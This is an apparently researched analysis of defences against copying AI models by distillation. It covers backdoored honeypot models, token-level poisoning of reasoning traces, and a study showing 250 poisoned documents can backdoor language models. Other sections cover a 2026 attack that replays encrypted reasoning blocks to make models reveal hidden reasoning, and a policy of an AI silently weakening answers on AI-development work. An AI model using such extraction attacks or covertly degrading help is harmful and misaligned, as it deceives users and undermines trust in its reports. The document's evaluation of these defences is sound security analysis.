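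Announcing the backdoor could still deter copying if removing it from a copy were expensive or unreliable. The copier would have to consider both the cost of the queries and the risk of selling a model whose backdoor a rival could trigger in public. An owner could even announce a backdoor that didn't exist. The deterrent depends on how confident copiers are that they can remove backdoors, so the pruning result helps the owner more than any of the success rates do.

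The experiments come closer to showing that the owner could disable a copy in use. They show that the trigger changes most answers once it is in the photograph, but not how it would get there. Wang's group itself pasted the trigger patch onto the test photographs, always 4 pixels from the upper-left corner. The owner of a real victim model can't control what a rival's customers send. If the owner buys access to the copy and sends it marked photographs, only the owner gets wrong answers.

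To disrupt the copy for anyone else, the owner would have to get the patch into other people's photographs. They might spread marked pictures online and wait for the rival's customers to submit them, or publish the trigger and let others use it. A sticker in front of a camera would rarely land in the right corner of the picture, and nobody tested whether the trigger works elsewhere. Tampering with the photographs on the rival's system would be more reliable, but would directly raise the question of hacking back. Publishing the trigger is simplest, and it might ruin the copy's reputation without the owner touching the copy. But it would also let people use the trigger against the rival's customers, and against the owner's service until the owner replaced the honeypot layer.

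### Has a copy that works been prevented?

Until someone uses the trigger, the copier has almost everything they wanted. A Knockoff copy of the bird classifier was 61.3 percent accurate without a defence and 60.0 percent accurate with HoneypotNet. In a similar test, prediction poisoning lowered such a copy's accuracy by more than 20 points. By that measure, HoneypotNet hardly prevents extraction. Dai and Dong (2026) object in *Let Them Steal* that it leaves the thief's gathering of knowledge "largely undefended". They are promoting a rival method, but the accuracy figures support their objection.

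The copier is harmed later, if at all, depending on how they use the model. A company that sells its copy as an image filter is at risk, because strangers choose the filter's inputs and some would like to fool it. A company that sorts its own photographs in private will probably never encounter the trigger. Neither will a laboratory that uses the copy for a month to label training data and then deletes it, although a model trained on those labels might inherit the weakness. *T2S* tested its watermark on such second-generation copies, but Wang's group did not test HoneypotNet's backdoor on them.

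## Can poisoned text spoil a copied language model?

HoneypotNet hides its backdoor in a classifier's probabilities, which many customers never look at. A language model's customers read the words it returns, so an owner who wants to spoil a copy has to change those words or control how the answers given to different accounts relate to one another.

### The nasty teacher

The idea of a model that does its job well but teaches badly comes from image classification. Ma, Chen and colleagues, in *Undistillable* (2021), called such a model a "nasty teacher". They trained it by solving

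min over T: E[CE(T(x), y)] − ω E[KL(T(x), A(x))]

T is the nasty teacher, x is a training photograph and y is its correct label. CE is the cross-entropy error, so the first term keeps T accurate. A is an ordinary network that has already learned the same task, and KL measures how far T's probabilities are from A's. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the two sets of probabilities apart. The number ω sets how much weight training gives to this separation relative to accuracy.

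For the husky photograph, a nasty teacher would still put dog first but might rank fox above wolf, which would teach a student the wrong similarities. In the experiments, such students did worse than students trained without a teacher. But a copier can avoid the damage by keeping only the top label, which the nasty teacher usually gets right.

Someone copying a language model often sees only its text, because many companies no longer return token probabilities. Misleading probabilities can then affect the copy only if they change which words the model chooses, and customers see that change too.

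An owner has a little more freedom to poison reasoning traces than other text, because a customer who only wants the answer to a mathematics problem might tolerate strange working, while a copier wants the working most of all.

### Antidistillation sampling

A language model normally assigns a probability to every possible next token, then draws one at random using those probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the probabilities before the draw to favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on them.

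As in prediction poisoning, the owner needs a stand-in for the copier's model, here a smaller language model called the proxy student. They also choose a test of the skill they want to protect, such as a set of mathematics problems, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly the proxy does on it. One small training step on a candidate token would change the proxy's weights to make that token more likely. The token is harmful if this step would increase ℓ.

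Checking this separately for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. For a very small step, however, the change in ℓ is proportional to the inner product of two gradients, that of ℓ and that of the token's log probability. This product also gives the rate at which the token's log probability changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction that increases ℓ. The owner can therefore calculate this direction, g, once, and save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly along it. For each candidate token w, the owner then compares the two copies:

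Δ(w) = [log p(w; θ_P + εg) − log p(w; θ_P)] / ε

θ_P is the proxy's weights and ε is a very small number. If the damaged proxy considers w more likely than the ordinary proxy does, Δ(w) is positive, and training on w would move a student towards the damaged version. The owner draws the next token with a probability proportional to

exp( log p(w; θ_T)/τ + λΔ(w) )

where θ_T is the teacher's weights. The temperature τ controls how often the teacher picks unlikely words, and λ sets the strength of the poisoning. With λ at zero, the teacher writes normally.

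Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.60, "thus" 0.30 and "but" 0.10, with τ at 1. If λΔ is −0.5 for "so", 0 for "thus" and 1 for "but", the new probabilities are about 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The teacher still picks "so" most often, though it now picks "but" almost three times as often as before. It picks every token this way, and each odd word becomes part of the text it continues from.

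Savani and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a student of 3 billion from a different model family. At one setting, the teacher still solved 70 percent of the problems, while the student became less accurate than it had been before training on the traces. The comparison method raised the temperature, which makes the teacher's word choices more random. It did the same harm to the student only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 percent.

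Those accuracy figures count only the final answers, but customers would also have to read the working, as shown in the published traces. At a setting where the teacher was right 82 percent of the time, its working on a problem about a girl saving for a wallet looked almost normal, although it ended with the name "Stingy Betty" for her. At 71 percent, a trace about a painter's sales began with the word "fiber" repeated several times and a statement that the model was not designed to help with sales calculations, before the teacher solved the problem correctly. A company could hardly sell working like that, even with the right answer at the end. At 28 percent, the working included long runs of broken English and Chinese.

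### What a slightly better copier recovers

The student in these tests trained on whatever the teacher wrote. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, repeated the experiment with the same models but more capable copiers. They used settings at which the teacher kept at least 70 percent accuracy. In the original test, one setting in this range lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 percent and the teacher's by 20 percent.

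Simple tidying of the collected text recovered much of the lost accuracy without any extra queries. It also raised the student above its untrained level at every setting in this range, so the stolen traces were still useful for training. When the copier could send at least twice as many queries as there were problems, the three weakest settings had almost no effect.

Libon and colleagues allowed the copier as many attempts as an honest customer would need, on average, to get a correct answer from the poisoned model. They argue that the extra queries don't give the copier an unfair advantage, because a customer who gets a wrong answer will also ask again. At the stronger settings, that many attempts allowed an almost complete recovery. Heavier poisoning also makes customers retry more often, so it is harder for the owner to treat a copier's retries as suspicious.

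The accuracy lost to poisoning therefore depends on what the test allows the copier to do. Libon and colleagues argue that researchers should always state how many queries the copier can send, how many different prompts it has and which API features it can use. They warn that a defence tested only against a passive copier may be worse than no defence, because the owner may stop looking for something better.

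### Rewriting the trace

The owner can also edit the teacher's trace after it is finished, instead of changing tokens during generation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In instruction-based rewriting, a second language model rewrites the trace, with instructions to keep it useful to the customer but make it less effective for training a student. This method can also plant a watermark. Gradient-based rewriting searches directly for changes that make a student worse.

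For example, the wallet problem takes four steps. Betty has half of the 100 dollars she needs, her parents give her 15, her grandparents give her 30, and she is 5 dollars short. A rewritten trace might give only the total of her savings and gifts, 95 dollars. The customer can still follow the argument, but the student is trained on fewer of the steps it should learn.

Rewording correct answers without changing their meaning probably does little to hinder distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026), a comparison of defences for language models, found it uniformly ineffective. Poisoned answers did slightly better, making the student worse at conversation but leaving its skill at specific tasks intact. The tests used teachers and students from the same model family and only one kind of copier, so other pairings might give different results. But the finding on rewording fits the wallet example, where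 the rewritten trace hinders the student only because it leaves something out.

### Answers that are good alone but repetitive together

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) claim to avoid this trade-off by leaving the quality of each answer unchanged. Their method instead changes how the answers given to different accounts relate to one another.

A language model's answer depends on the prompt and on the random numbers it uses to draw each token. Normally, every request gets fresh random numbers, so two accounts that ask the same question get different wordings and sometimes different solutions. Under the new method, the owner sorts prompts into buckets by meaning and counts how many prompts each account has sent from each bucket. The bucket and the count determine the random numbers.

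For an account's third question about, say, compound interest, the model uses the random numbers reserved for third questions on that subject. The account's fourth question gets different ones, so one person who keeps asking still sees as much variety as before. But all accounts share the same random numbers for their third questions about compound interest, so if those questions are nearly the same, the answers will be too. A copier who spreads similar questions over 100 accounts may therefore pay for many near-duplicates.

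The theory concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a student's error on the answers it trained on and its error on new ones. With K accounts sending T queries each, the usual upper limit on this gap is proportional to 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of the method, which ignores the content of prompts, all the accounts receive the same T answers, so the limit is proportional to 1/√T instead. With 100 accounts sending 1,000 queries each, the copier has 100,000 answers but learns as if from 1,000, and the limit on the gap is ten times the usual one.

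The full version replaces K with N, the number of buckets the copier's questions fall into. If the questions fall into 10 buckets, the copier learns as if from 10,000 answers, and at 100 or more buckets this part of the calculation gives the owner no advantage. The theorem also assumes that similar prompts produce similar answers when the random numbers are the same, and it adds terms that grow with the variety of questions within a bucket.

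These are upper limits on the gap, and a higher limit does not by itself prove that the student will be worse. Diao and colleagues reply that such limits are known to be close to the true values. This argument supports the simple version better than the full one, whose limit has several extra terms.

In the language-model experiments, the teacher was a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. The copier took problems from training collections, had the teacher reword each one nine times, and collected answers to all ten versions. To imitate imperfect sorting, prompts in the same bucket received the same random numbers with a probability of 0.7. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

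| Test and student | Before distillation | After, no defence | After, with defence | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

The defence clearly reduced the copier's gains, but the copier still kept more than half of them in every test. The tests also favoured the defence, because nine of every ten prompts were rewordings of another prompt. The defence would have had much less material to use against a copier who sent tens of thousands of different problems once each.

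For image generators, the defence was much less effective when the link between accounts was weaker. Diao and colleagues measured the distance between the student's pictures and real photographs, where lower is better. It was 8.5 without the defence and 29.8 when accounts shared all their random numbers. When the shared part was reduced to 0.7 and the sorting was only 70 percent reliable, the distance was 9.2, hardly worse than with no defence.

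The defence is also "lossless" only for a person who uses one account. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who test a model through many accounts would get less varied answers, and suggest giving them a separate kind of access. A firm whose employees each have an account could have the same problem if it pooled their results. A copier who worked out how the owner sorts prompts could get around the defence by sending all similar questions from one account, or by rewording them so that they fall into different buckets. Diao and colleagues say this would be difficult but offer no guarantee against it.

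Even so, this defence is gentler than antidistillation sampling. It doesn't try to identify copiers, so no customer is penalised by mistake, and the answers contain only words the model would have written anyway.

### A honeypot made of true facts

Dai and Dong propose a defence called Knowledge Trap in place of HoneypotNet's backdoor. It also avoids false answers, and tries to make copiers use up their queries on facts that won't help them.

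For each subject, the owner prepares about 1,500 questions and answers that are correct but of little practical use. The medical set includes humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. A filter removes any topic that noticeably improves a test model's performance. Each answer mentions at least three other topics from the collection, so that a copier who follows up on new terms keeps finding more of these topics.

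The owner gives each query a suspicion score that rises if the query is long, contains words such as "define" or "explain", or comes late in a long session. Once the score passes 0.6, the system adds a short sentence mentioning one of the planted topics to its normal answers. Anyone who then asks about that topic gets the prepared answer.

This wastes the copier's queries and makes the copy a little less useful, but it does not mark the copy. The planted facts are true and public, so a rival model that reproduces them could have learned them elsewhere. The copy also has no trigger that the owner could use later.

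Dai and Dong measured how often a copy gave the same answer as the victim, GPT-4.1, on medical, financial and legal questions. After 500 queries, the average agreement was 44.0 percent without the defence and 37.8 percent with it. On one set of medical questions, agreement fell only from 62.3 to 54.1 percent, even though about three-quarters of the copier's queries had gone to planted topics. This suggests that the copy needed relatively few useful answers, or that it agreed with the victim on many questions before the copying began.

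The defence works best against a copier who bases each question on terms in the previous answer, and it hardly affects one who works through a list prepared in advance. The suspicion score resets with each session, and when the copier split the 500 queries among 20 sessions, the loss of agreement shrank to 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The companies that accused Chinese laboratories in 2026 described thousands of accounts, which would make such splitting easy.

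None of the 8,242 test questions used in place of honest customers' queries raised a false alarm, but benchmark questions are a poor substitute for a doctor who spends an afternoon asking for explanations. In a separate test of heavy legitimate use, 95 percent of scores were no higher than 0.57, which leaves little room below the threshold of 0.6. The score also depends on how much of the copier's total budget the session has used, a number a real owner would have to guess.

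A false alarm would do less harm than a poisoned answer, but it might still do some. One of the added sentences begins "This mechanism shares similarities with" and then names a planted topic, which the system picks for its links to other planted topics rather than its relevance to the question. The answer could then falsely claim that a modern drug works in a similar way to humoral pathology, even if the facts it gives about humoral pathology are true.

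### How much poison is enough?

Research on backdoors suggests that a copier may not be able to make poison harmless by mixing the stolen answers with a large amount of other data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a joint study in 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, and added documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

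If only the proportion of poisoned text mattered, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents. It didn't, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more clean text doesn't show the model what else to write after the phrase.

Poison meant to make a model worse in general has no such protection. If an owner trains a student model to make mistakes in arithmetic, every correct calculation in the student's other training data counteracts that training. More clean data should therefore weaken this kind of poison, which is why antidistillation sampling has to affect nearly every answer.

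The owner of a copied model is also in a weaker position than the attackers in the 2025 study, who wrote whole documents containing both the trigger and the response. When someone copies a model through its API, the owner controls only the answers, because the copier writes the prompts. The owner would therefore have to put both the trigger and the response in the answer, where customers could see them. A copier may also check answers for correctness before training on them, which would easily remove gibberish.

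A backdoor already inside the teacher doesn't necessarily reach the student either. De Muri, Vero and colleagues found in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) that earlier types of backdoor in language models mostly disappeared during distillation, because their triggers rarely occurred in ordinary text. Backdoors whose triggers combined several common words survived. Similarly, HoneypotNet's trigger has to strengthen features that already appear in ordinary photographs. The 2025 results show that backdoors can reach a copied language model, but not that an owner could plant one through an API without customers noticing.

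### After reinforcement learning

Most tests of these defences measure the student as soon as distillation ends. A laboratory that wants a competitive model would normally then train it by reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether antidistillation sampling still works after this step.

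They poisoned the teacher's traces at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. They trained a Qwen student with 0.5 billion weights on each set of traces, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on the same problems. They repeated the experiment at the two milder strengths with a Llama student of 3 billion weights. The table gives the students' average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of mathematics problems.

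| Traces used for distillation | Qwen, before reinforcement learning | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unpoisoned | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Low poisoning | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Mild poisoning | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| High poisoning | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

In the Qwen experiment, mild poisoning lowered the student's score after distillation by more than seven points, but reinforcement learning removed the whole difference. Only the strongest poisoning did lasting damage, and it left the teacher almost useless. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that tests without reinforcement learning can give owners a false sense of security.

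Their explanation is that distillation makes a student try a wider range of approaches, including some it would hardly ever have found by itself. If the student now solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts, its accuracy on that problem is still only 2 percent, but reinforcement learning can find the successful attempt and make it more common. Poisoned traces may therefore lower the student's accuracy while leaving enough good approaches for reinforcement learning to work with.

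However, the Qwen result is weaker evidence than it appears. A student that received no traces reached 40.3 percent after reinforcement learning, only 0.3 points below the one trained on unpoisoned traces. The stolen traces added almost nothing to the final score, so the poison had little benefit to remove.

The traces mattered more to the Llama student, where unpoisoned ones raised the score after reinforcement learning by 3.6 points. The damage from poisoning also lasted in this student. Even low poisoning left it two points below one that had never seen the traces, so the copier would have done better without them. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may simply have learned from a worse teacher, and acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work. They also believe no company would accept a 10 percent loss in the teacher's performance, which is probably a stronger objection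 to the defence than the Qwen figures are.

The same paper tested the defence that companies use, hiding the reasoning trace and showing a summary. Libon and colleagues class both these summaries and the fake tool definitions in Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, as ways of altering output to hinder distillation. Javaheri's group trained Llama students on material derived from the summaries and answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, these students were about as good at hard mathematics problems as students trained on the full traces. The group got a similar result with an open model. They reported their findings to the companies before publishing.

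The summaries helped because they contained the important steps. If a customer can use a summary to check the model's reasoning, a student model can probably learn from it. The owner could leave out more, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs all of it, as does someone copying the model.

These students all had at most 3 billion weights, and the tests were all in mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to skills such as giving advice or holding a conversation, because no simple check shows which attempts were good. *DistillGuard* found that conversation was also where poisoned answers did some harm. Poison might therefore last longer in a copied chatbot than in a copied mathematics model, though neither group tested this. Javaheri and colleagues also did not test backdoors. Rewarding correct answers to ordinary problems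 would do little to remove a hidden behaviour that those problems never trigger.

### Judging queries in batches

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence which treats each answer separately can work across all subjects, because a single request from a copier may be identical to a customer's. They make an exception for narrow subjects where refusing is acceptable. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does not answer certain cybersecurity questions, and the company says this stopped a rival's attempt to copy that ability.

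For everything else, they recommend batch-level defences, which analyse many related requests together. These could also catch copiers who use a model to grade answers instead of imitating its text. Liu and colleagues' detector, which assesses 1,500 requests at a time, is one such defence. Diao's method also works across requests, although it doesn't need to identify copiers.

According to Javaheri and colleagues, the batch-level systems companies now use probably recognise a copying campaign only after it has happened. Stopping one in progress is harder because copiers spread their requests over many accounts.

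## What have AI companies done, and what happened when they hid it?

Anthropic and OpenAI ban accounts in bulk and restrict access to reasoning traces. Both have published figures on how well this works. Anthropic has also built, or prepared to build, less visible defences. In June 2026 it disclosed hidden limits on a new model in a long technical document. Within days it apologised and made the limits visible.

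### The fake-tools flag

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of harvesting over 16 million exchanges and described its countermeasures. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* lists classifiers that detect copying, "behavioral fingerprinting", stricter account checks and the sharing of technical evidence with other companies. It also lists changes to products and models that make their outputs less useful for illicit training, and these changes would be active defences.

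On 31 March, the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, leaked. It contained a flag, a switch the program checks before running a feature, whose name referred to fake tools. Tools are functions a language model can call, for example to open a file or run a test. The model identifies its tools from written definitions included in the request. Libon and colleagues count fake tool definitions as a defence against distillation.

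The purpose is probably to contaminate the copier's training data. Suppose a request defines two real tools, which read files and run tests, and a fake one that supposedly searches invoices. A student model trained on thousands of such exchanges might learn to call tools that don't exist. This explanation fits the countermeasures Anthropic had announced in February, but it is inferred from the flag's name and from how student models learn.

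Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's servers. Its code can show which settings the program sends and how it handles the replies, but not what the servers do with them. The flag therefore can't show whether Anthropic ever added fake tools to real exchanges, which accounts received them or whether any student model became worse. Engineers also leave flags in programs for abandoned or unfinished features.

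If the defence was running, the leak probably weakened it, because a copier who knows about fake tools can discard every exchange that mentions a tool they didn't supply.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage in which Anthropic said Fable 5 would give less effective help with frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up training across many computers and designing specialised chips. The company wouldn't tell users when it was limiting an answer.

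The passage named three methods. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model read it. Anthropic could also use steering vectors, lists of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The third method was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights.

Anthropic's defence against distillation was separate from these hidden limits. In the same passage, the company grouped distillation attempts with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, where its interventions were visible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that Fable 5 passed requests in those areas to an older model, Opus, and told the user. The two policies are easy to confuse because both concern rival developers. Anthropic's main reason for the hidden limits was that recent models can speed up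 their own development, but it added that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models.

The system card is therefore not evidence that Anthropic secretly altered its answers to copiers. In it, Anthropic calls its distillation measures visible, which is hard to reconcile with the fake-tools flag because customers would be unlikely to notice a fake tool. Perhaps the feature wasn't running in June, or Anthropic was thinking only of blocked requests.

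Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If 100,000 organisations each sent 1,000 requests a month, the limits would affect 30,000 of the 100 million requests. If those 30,000 all came from 100 organisations, each would receive 300 weakened answers a month, or 30 percent of its requests. The share would be lower if the affected organisations used Claude more than most, as AI laboratories probably do.

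Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that frontier language-model development cannot be clearly separated from other AI research, including much work on safety. It adds that Anthropic's earlier safeguards often blocked harmless requests, so researchers had good reason to expect the limits to affect more work than the company intended. It also asks, in effect, why Anthropic needed to hide the limits when it could already withhold help openly.

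A researcher who asks how to speed up a training run and gets a poor suggestion can't tell whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake produced it. They might spend a week testing the suggestion. If a notice told them a safeguard was active, they could rephrase the question or use another model.

Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. On 11 June, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company had told *Wired* it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, show users each time this happened, and give API developers a reason for each refusal. The restriction itself remained, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

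Anthropic also said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

Hidden limits are harder to probe. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until the model answers, learning a little more about where the boundary is with each attempt. If the limit is hidden, they have to judge whether each answer is worse than it should be, which is slower and less certain.

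The claim about false positives is harder to accept, because customers can't see the errors and so can't report them. Anthropic could estimate the number of false positives by checking a sample of flagged requests, but it would have to decide which were harmless without hearing from the people who sent them.

### Suspicion after the reversal

Alibaba reportedly banned Claude Code as well. The ban alone would be weak evidence that the program contained anything harmful, because Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying Claude on a huge scale and either company had reasons to end the relationship.

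In November, critics claimed that Claude sabotages users' machine-learning work, and Anthropic denied it. Individual failures can't settle the dispute, because language models often make mistakes in machine-learning code even when no safeguard is involved. A fair test would hold the difficulty constant. For example, a tester could prepare 500 programming tasks in two versions that require identical code, one described as part of a large language model and the other as part of a weather model. If Claude did clearly worse on the first version, and an independent group got the same result, the claim would deserve serious attention.

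The June episode made such claims more believable, because Anthropic had planned to weaken some answers without telling the users who received them. But Anthropic had published that plan before critics found it, which is some reason to doubt that the company would later run a similar policy in complete secrecy.

### How copiers read encrypted reasoning

Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI did later in the year responded to one weakness in their APIs. Both companies encrypt a model's reasoning before sending it to developers. As Tom's Hardware explains, the developer's program keeps the encrypted block and sends it back with each new request, so the provider doesn't have to store it. The provider then decrypts the block so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

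A copier can exploit this without breaking the encryption. The copier asks a hard question and receives an answer with an encrypted block, then replaces the question with an instruction to write out all earlier reasoning and sends the altered conversation back with the same block. The server decrypts the block, and the model may copy its contents into the visible answer.

A copier could also move the block to a different model. Tom's Hardware describes *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated 10 August, in which independent researchers tested this on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In early July, they gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, the same attacks no longer worked.

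This is some of the best evidence from 2026, because outsiders found the weakness and OpenAI confirmed that the attack paths were real. The claims about who exploited it rest on the companies' own investigations. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and used new sessions to turn it back into readable traces. Anthropic also said that over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, or five or six a day, which is too few for PRADA to judge a typical account.

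OpenAI said it first saw the campaign against its models in the first week of July, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company had fully disrupted it by 28 July. OpenAI blocked the method that let someone replay another user's encrypted reasoning. It also added checks that run as the model writes an answer and hold the answer back if it seems to be exposing hidden reasoning. Copies of its models hosted by partner companies still needed the same protection.

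### Anthropic's open measures

Anthropic's main response was to tie each block of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when the model wrote the block. If a developer has changed any of them, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. In that case, the model continues without that reasoning, and the response lists the removed blocks.

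The company applied the rule first to API accounts created on or after 31 August, where it said it saw the most abuse. For older accounts, the rule covers only the newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Customers who use Claude through Anthropic's own applications don't have to change anything.

Some honest developers also edit earlier messages in a conversation. A coding agent that has exchanged 200 messages with Claude may replace the first 150 with a short summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This resembles the editing that copiers use, so the next API request fails. Removing the old reasoning avoids the error, but Anthropic warns that it can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which developers pay for. The company offers its own summarising feature instead. Developers who add reminders or change tools partway through a conversation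 may also have to rewrite their programs.

A separate rule prevents one account from reading reasoning that an unrelated account obtained. This stops a copier from moving harvested transcripts to a new account after Anthropic bans the old one. The API drops the reasoning and continues without an error message, so a legitimate user who switches accounts may notice only a slower and more expensive reply. Anthropic has published the rule, but an affected user might not realise it applies to them.

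Anthropic also trained classifiers to recognise requests for hidden reasoning. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* gives two examples of blocked requests: asking Claude to translate its previous reasoning into another language, or to repeat it between special tags. Internal and external testers looked for ways around the classifiers, and Anthropic blocked the ones they found. The system covers the company's more capable models but not necessarily its weaker ones.

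The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic's claim of a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. If the rate were exactly 0.1 percent per request and the errors were independent, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would still have a 63 percent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. In practice, the errors would probably fall mostly on customers whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason.

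A third group of measures makes it harder for attackers to keep a campaign going. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic links accounts by their wording, timing and payment methods, and said it had banned tens of thousands of them, often within two hours of a campaign's start. This is faster than Javaheri and colleagues expected of batch-level systems, but at the average rate Anthropic alleged for Alibaba between May and July, two hours would still be enough for more than 130,000 exchanges.

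Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, so copiers who try many wordings now pay for those failures. Suppose each attempt costs one cent and one in 100 succeeds. A stolen trace then costs one cent if failures are free, but a dollar if the copier pays for them. Proof of work uses the same principle, but this charge doesn't affect customers whose requests the classifier allows. KultureGeek notes that a customer blocked by mistake may find the charge hard to accept.

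Anthropic also told customers to adapt their programs to these defences, and The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of them.

### What the 90 to 99 percent measures

Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, that early evidence suggested its methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times reports the same result, quoting the number of extracted reasoning tokens as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

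Both figures are Anthropic's own, and KultureGeek points out that they aren't an independent audit. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so if copiers found a method that its systems missed, the measured total would fall even though the copying continued. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attempt against the new defences, so the figure reflects copiers who may not have adapted to them yet.

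Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much worse the copies became. Anthropic had alleged more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone. If the new defences had cut that campaign by 90 to 99 percent, between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges would have remained. The upper figure is close to the total for all three February campaigns, which Anthropic called industrial-scale. This comparison is only rough, because reasoning tokens and exchanges are different units, but it suggests that the difference between 90 and 99 percent matters a good deal.

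The reduction also concerns reasoning, while copiers still receive Claude's answers and summaries, from which the students in Javaheri's experiments learned well.

### OpenAI's extraction test

On 20 November, OpenAI reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation* the results of an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover protected reasoning and adapted their methods as they went. When they targeted reasoning from an earlier prompt, their average success rate was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent when they targeted reasoning from the current request.

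This test is more convincing than many of the academic ones because it included attackers that adapt, but OpenAI designed and ran it. The published rates are also averages over six attacking models, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If each attacker made the same number of attempts, an average of 0.2 percent could mean that one succeeded 1.2 percent of the time and the other five never did. A real copier would use the most successful attacker. At 1.2 percent, a million attempts would yield 12,000 traces if nobody banned the accounts.

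OpenAI's defences resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the new models to refuse requests for their reasoning and added classifiers that check the prompts and answers. Its API ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the reasoning if someone edits the earlier messages. Older models with weaker safeguards can't read the new models' reasoning, which blocks the method the independent researchers demonstrated in July. OpenAI said it takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

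The test measured how often attackers recovered hidden reasoning. OpenAI separately studied how well a model could be trained without that reasoning, by training copies of the same student model on two kinds of data. One kind contained only what users normally see, such as final answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use. The other included the teacher model's exact reasoning. Students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, they kept their advantage when the models could use more computation on each problem.

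This partly conflicts with Javaheri's result for mathematics, where summaries worked about as well as full traces. Both results could hold if full traces matter more in cybersecurity than in school and competition mathematics, but neither study tested this directly. Javaheri's student models were also small, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to show that hidden reasoning is worth protecting.

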